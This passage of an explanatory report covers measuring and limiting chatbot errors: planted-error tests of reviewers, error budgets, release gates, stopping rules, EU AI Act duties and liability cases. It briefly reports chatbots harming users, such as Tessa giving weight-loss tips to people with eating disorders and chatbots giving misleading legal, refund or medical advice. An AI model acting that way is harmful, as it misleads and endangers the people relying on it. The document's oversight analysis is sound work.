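*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used this technique on AI reviewers of scientific papers, and the errors it inserted are good models for tests of human reviewers. One changed a "2.25× speed-up" in one part of a paper to "2.5×", which contradicted the results. Another changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim that the method was consistently better. A third reversed a statement about whether the training and test data overlapped. A careful reader could detect each error from the paper itself, so missing one was the reviewer's fault.

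For a tenancy chatbot, the company could change sixty days' notice to thirty, cite a real case that doesn't support the claim, or delete an exception. It should also reuse the chatbot's own mistakes. A detail the chatbot invented often fits the text around it, while a number changed by hand may clash with the next sentence and be easier to spot.

A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 has a measured rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%.

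The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors got past her:

errors missed = errors caught × (1 − catch rate) / catch rate

If a reviewer caught 48 real errors in a month and her catch rate is 80%, she probably missed about 12. Because that rate is estimated from only 20 planted errors, she could have missed anywhere from about 4 to 34. The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

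Reviewers catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so planting too many would inflate the catch rate being measured. In the flagged queue, where errors are already common, replacing one draft in a hundred with a planted error would barely change the error rate. At that rate of planting, a reviewer who checks 72 drafts a day would need about 139 working days to see 100 planted errors. The 160 reviewers in the earlier example would together see about 115 in a single day. The company could therefore measure the whole team's catch rate almost immediately, but would need several months to measure each reviewer's.

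The company should plant errors of every important kind and report the results for each kind separately. A reviewer who catches 95% of wrong dates but only 40% of unsupported citations may have an acceptable average, but she shouldn't check legal memos alone, because they rely on citations. The company should also include some answers it knows to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them.

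### Warnings to ordinary users

Most chatbot answers never reach a reviewer, so only the user can catch an error. Users may know little about the subject and are not paid to check.

A warning can help people catch errors. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers, answers with minor hallucinations and answers with major ones, with or without a warning that the content might be inaccurate. The warning improved their detection of hallucinations and did not significantly reduce their belief in the genuine answers. Participants found minor hallucinations more believable than major ones, which is a concern because an error that looks minor, such as one wrong digit in a dose, can be dangerous.

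An unfamiliar warning in an experiment may affect users more than a permanent line of small print under every answer. The small print also doesn't help users identify which answers to doubt. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, 49 of every 50 warnings will appear under correct answers.

Confidence scores and sources give more specific information. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which 5,151 people evaluated answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Both kinds of indicator changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. In ordinary use people often never find out, so they may act on their first impression. Participants in related interviews and a survey disagreed about what an AI's confidence meant. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they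 saw.

Yazan and colleagues found that people continued to rely on a chatbot's answers even when they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked and others never did, depending mainly on the user's characteristics. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this may be because careful people are more likely to look for a second source.

According to McVerry, Liao and Sundar found that a verification website could make people more sceptical. But a user who doubts everything will also reject correct answers, so a test of such a tool should count both the false answers that users reject and the true ones that they accept.

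A warning to users can't replace trained reviewers. If half of a company's users never check answers, at least half of the errors will go unnoticed, even if the other half catch every error they see. Users who have never checked an answer are also unlikely to start when an error could do serious harm, such as in an answer about a child's medicine.

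## Setting limits, stopping rules and responsibility

A company may know how often its chatbot is wrong, how many errors its detector flags and how many of those its reviewers correct. It still has to decide whether the remaining errors are few enough to keep the chatbot running.

In the service described earlier, 2,000 of the 100,000 daily answers are wrong, and the detector sends 1,600 of those to reviewers. If the reviewers catch 70% of them, 880 wrong answers a day still reach users, an error rate of 0.88%. If they catch only 40%, the number rises to 1,360, or 1.36%.

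The same calculation can guide spending. Raising the reviewers' catch rate from 40% to 50% would stop another 160 errors a day. Raising the detector's catch rate from 80% to 90% would stop only another 80, because the reviewers would miss most of the extra errors it flagged.

### Errors that pass every check

These figures hold only if the company measured the 70% or 40% on errors like those in the reviewers' real queue. If it tests the detector and the reviewers separately on a general sample of errors and multiplies the two rates, the result could be misleading, because some errors are hard for both to catch. For example, the detector has little evidence against a falsehood that the chatbot repeats on every attempt, and the reviewer has little reason to doubt it if it is also fluent.

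Suppose the 2,000 errors are of two kinds:

| | Clumsy errors | Fluent, consistent errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number a day | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share the detector flags | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Share reviewers catch when they see them | 80% | 20% | 65% |

Multiplying the averages suggests that the detector and reviewers together stop 52% of the errors and let 960 through. They actually let 825 through, because the detector mostly flags clumsy errors, which reviewers are good at catching. But 465 of those 825 errors are fluent ones. Fluent errors rise from a quarter of all errors to more than half of those that get through, and users are unlikely to notice them either.

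The overlap does harm when either check alone could stop an error. Suppose the software blocks every answer it flags and reviewers read all the others. An error gets out only if both miss it. Multiplying the miss rates, 20% and 35%, as if the misses were independent, gives 7%, or 140 errors a day. The true number is 275, and almost all of those errors are fluent.

Measuring the combined error rate directly is therefore safer. The company can take a random sample of the answers users received and have people who took no part in the review check them for errors. This also counts any errors the reviewers introduced.

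### Limits by severity

Whether 880 errors a day is acceptable depends on how much harm they do. A single limit for all errors would be too strict for errors about opening hours or too loose for errors about doses.

One way to set a limit is to start from the harm:

highest acceptable error rate = acceptable number of harmful outcomes / (number of answers × chance that an error causes harm)

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day about doses, or 3.65 million in ten years. The pharmacy wants no more than one serious injury in that time, and it estimates that one wrong answer in 100 would cause such an injury. It can then accept 100 wrong answers in ten years, an error rate of about 0.003%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, it would have to check about 110,000 answers and find no errors.

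Few pharmacies could do that, so the sensible decision is to send dose questions to a pharmacist. Checking a 2% limit for opening hours takes only 150 answers without an error. The chance of harm is the least certain number in the calculation because it is usually a guess. If one wrong dose in ten caused an injury, the limit would have to be ten times stricter.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that precautions should depend on how severe and how uncertain a risk is. It draws on the "reasonably practicable" standard in safety regulation, which in British law requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If 8% of the chatbot's dose answers are wrong and a pharmacist catches 70% of the errors, a £2 review stops an error in 5.6% of cases. Each wrong dose prevented therefore costs about £36, which would be hard to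 call disproportionate.

### Evidence for release

A release gate is a decision point that a chatbot has to pass before the public can use it. Before seeing the results, the company should write down the limit and the evidence it will require, since a team that has spent months on a product will be tempted to explain away bad results.

The evidence should take chance into account. If the limit is 1% and the company checks 2,000 answers, the rule could be:

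| Errors in 2,000 answers | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | All below 1% | Release |
| 12 to 29 | Includes 1% | Keep the release small and check more answers |
| 30 or more | All above 1% | Hold back or withdraw |

Under this rule, both versions of the service above would usually fall in the middle row. To have a 50% chance of a clear verdict, the company would have to check about 4,000 answers to show that an error rate of 1.36% is over the limit, and about 23,000 to show that a rate of 0.88% is under it. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass a check of 2,000 answers about 70% of the time. A company close to its limit may therefore find it cheaper to reduce errors than to prove that it is under the limit.

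Besides an overall rate, the company needs results for each severity class, a measurement of the judge model's mistakes, and a trial with real reviewers at the expected workload. It should also check what happens when search fails or the detector stops working, and confirm that staff can switch the chatbot off.

Some failures appear only when testers deliberately look for them. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom* gives the example of a tester who poses as a distressed user with ambiguous symptoms and gets cheerful reassurance from the chatbot. The article's main argument for gates is that a poorly tested chatbot looks just like a well-tested one, so users can't protect themselves by choosing carefully.

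A staged release limits the damage if the tests were wrong. The company can first let only staff see the chatbot's drafts, then offer it to 1% of customers. At an error rate of 1.36%, about 14 wrong answers a day would reach customers at the 1% stage, compared with 1,360 at full release.

### When to restrict, withdraw or warn users

After release, the company needs rules for stopping. The right response depends on the cause as well as the error rate:

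| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed error that could cause serious injury | Stop answering on that topic until someone finds the cause |
| A drift alarm soon after a model update | Return to the previous version |
| A drift alarm after a price or rule has changed | Restrict the topic and correct the source |
| More flagged answers than reviewers can handle | Decline the riskiest questions |
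| Confidence interval entirely above the limit | Withdraw the chatbot |

A rollback, or return to the previous version, helps only if the update caused the problem. If a regulator has changed a price cap, the previous version will quote the old cap too. A company that rents its model from a developer must also make sure the previous version is still available.

The company shouldn't wait for statistical proof before acting on a serious error. A single wrong dose may be a chance error, but pausing the chatbot's answers on one topic for a day does far less harm than a second injury.

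A rollback doesn't help people who already have a wrong answer. When staff confirm an error, they should search the logs for other answers containing it and contact anyone who could still act on it. This works well for a specific mistake, such as an invented refund rule, but not for an error rate, because finding 27 errors in a sample of 2,000 answers doesn't show which other customers received wrong answers.

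In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa. Within days it was giving weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders, and the association shut it down, according to Stanford Law School. A factual benchmark might well have missed the problem, because a tip can be accurate and still be dangerous to the person receiving it. Companies that dismiss the staff who used to answer questions also lose their simplest fallback if the chatbot fails.

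*AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, an article by the law firm Foley, reports that New York City's chatbot for residents gave advice that would have led people to break city and federal laws. The topics included food safety and public health. The article doesn't mention any error limit set in advance.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these measures compulsory, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk.

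The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so a company could train its staff on automation bias and never find out whether the training worked.

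The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system's accuracy to be "appropriate" and consistent throughout its life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold, and a declared accuracy of 95% could come from easy questions or hard ones. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually make such figures comparable.

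The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident is widespread or severe, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Post-Market Monitoring Guide*.

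Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples:

| Purpose of the chatbot | Classification |
|---|---|
| Answers an official's legal questions about one applicant's eligibility for care benefits | High-risk |
| Gives the official facts such as the applicant's age, which the official must review | Exempt |
| Judges how urgent a message to a mental health crisis service is | High-risk |
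| Helps a customer complete a credit application | Not high-risk |

The exemption in the second row depends on the official reviewing the facts. A wrong age could still decide a claim if the official accepted it without checking, which is the risk identified in Article 14. These boundaries may not be final, because the Commission's classification guidelines were a draft open for comments until June 23, 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

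Most customer service chatbots, such as an airline's or an energy supplier's, would probably not be high-risk. The Act's transparency rules still apply to them, including the rule that people must know they are dealing with an AI, but these rules don't require the chatbot's answers to be right. The rules generally took effect on August 2, 2026, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains.

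The requirements on oversight and accuracy were due to apply from the same date, but an amending regulation of July 8, 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding on benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The monitoring article wasn't postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply yet, so it presumably has little practical effect before the new dates.

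Systems already in use get more time. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended rule, under which a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A benefits chatbot launched in mid-2027 could therefore run for three years without meeting the accuracy requirement. It isn't obvious whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant design change.

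Responsibility falls mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. That may be a small firm that built its chatbot on a large developer's model. For high-risk systems, the Act requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to giving the provider the information and technical access it needs. The provider should make sure the agreement covers notice of model updates, because an unannounced update could make its test results out of date.

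### Guidance and liability in North America

The United States has no equivalent federal law. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and gives no error limits. It recommends that organisations decide explicitly whether a system should go into use and make someone responsible for switching it off if it doesn't perform as intended.

Companies may learn what the law expects of them only after something goes wrong. In the best-known case, from Canada, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada did not in fact allow applications after the trip, and it refused a refund.

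In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline was careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

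The chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal held that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another, which is a problem for companies that rely on links and small print to protect them. The decision didn't establish what kind of chatbot this was, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it may not have used AI.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also presented a weak case, because it didn't explain how the chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it relied on. The test was whether the company took reasonable care, so another company might do better if it could produce its release tests, monitoring results and a record of how quickly it fixed known errors. A 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, a defence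 similar to Air Canada's.

American states are also using general consumer protection law. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, especially for children. Much of the alleged harm involves violence, suicide and delusions. But the states also argue that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and they cite dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

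*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. The company said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes it as saying that "no system can be perfect". No system can avoid every factual error either, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI described the product accurately.

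Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. Its suit adds product liability and tort claims, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. If courts accept product liability, a plaintiff could argue that the chatbot itself was defective, regardless of what the advertising promised.

A private suit is more directly about factual accuracy. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, sent Scott Winters several hundred messages of inaccurate personal medical advice, including one that reassured him about his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure.

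The plaintiffs still have to prove all of these allegations, but the allegations give companies a reason to advertise only what they have measured. Stanford Law School notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against DoNotPay over deceptive claims about its AI's legal abilities.

### Independent auditors

A company that tests its own chatbot chooses the questions, the judge model and the results it publishes. Outsiders can repeat a public benchmark, but they can't examine the company's live conversations or its reviewers' work. An independent auditor with access to both could mark a fresh sample of answers, plant errors in the review queue and check whether the company followed its stopping rules.

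Full Fact argues for auditors who are not embedded in the companies, and reports that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC much the same. Full Fact is a charity that tests chatbots, so it has some stake in the idea. The argument is still good because it applies most strongly to figures that nobody outside the company can currently check, such as the error rate after human review.

Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that a company hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient. The amended AI Act offers an alternative for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for supervising them. According to EUR-Lex, the Office can appoint independent experts and auditors, demand access to a system, and restrict or withdraw it. It can also recover its costs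 from a company that it finds has broken the rules.

Auditors would need access to private conversations, which creates a risk of leaks, and they would need expertise in medicine or tax law as well as statistics. An annual audit could also be out of date within weeks if the company updated its model. It would be more useful to audit the monitoring system and to require a new test after major updates.

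### The cost of strict limits

Strict gates cost money. Foley describes human review as a "tax" on AI output, and the firm warns that if errors are common enough, checking and correcting them can cancel out the time AI saves. A local clinic can't spread the cost of a 23,000-answer test over millions of customers, as a large company can.

Delaying an update can also cause errors. Suppose an update would lower a chatbot's error rate from 2% to 1.5%. For a service with 100,000 answers a day, each week of delay at the gate adds 3,500 wrong answers before review. At the gate, the company should therefore compare the update with the version already in use, as well as with a fixed limit. It still has to check serious errors separately.

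Restrictions withhold useful answers. If 5,000 of the 100,000 daily questions are about doses and the chatbot gets 8% of them wrong, refusing them all prevents 400 wrong answers and withholds 4,600 right ones. When nobody else is available to answer, refusing is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 11.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is very likely for questions about doses, but much less likely for questions about where to find vitamins in the shop.

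Stanford Law School acknowledges that slower release delays access, particularly for people who can't easily see a doctor or afford a lawyer, but calls the alternative "indefensible". That seems right for an eating-disorder helpline and too strong for a chatbot that recommends films. For uses between these two, the case for delay depends on what people would do without the chatbot. If a company's telephone staff give wrong answers 3% of the time, holding back a chatbot with an error rate of 0.88% would leave customers with more errors, though this argues against delay only if the chatbot's errors are no more serious. Companies should therefore test their staff with the same questions before setting the chatbot's error limit.
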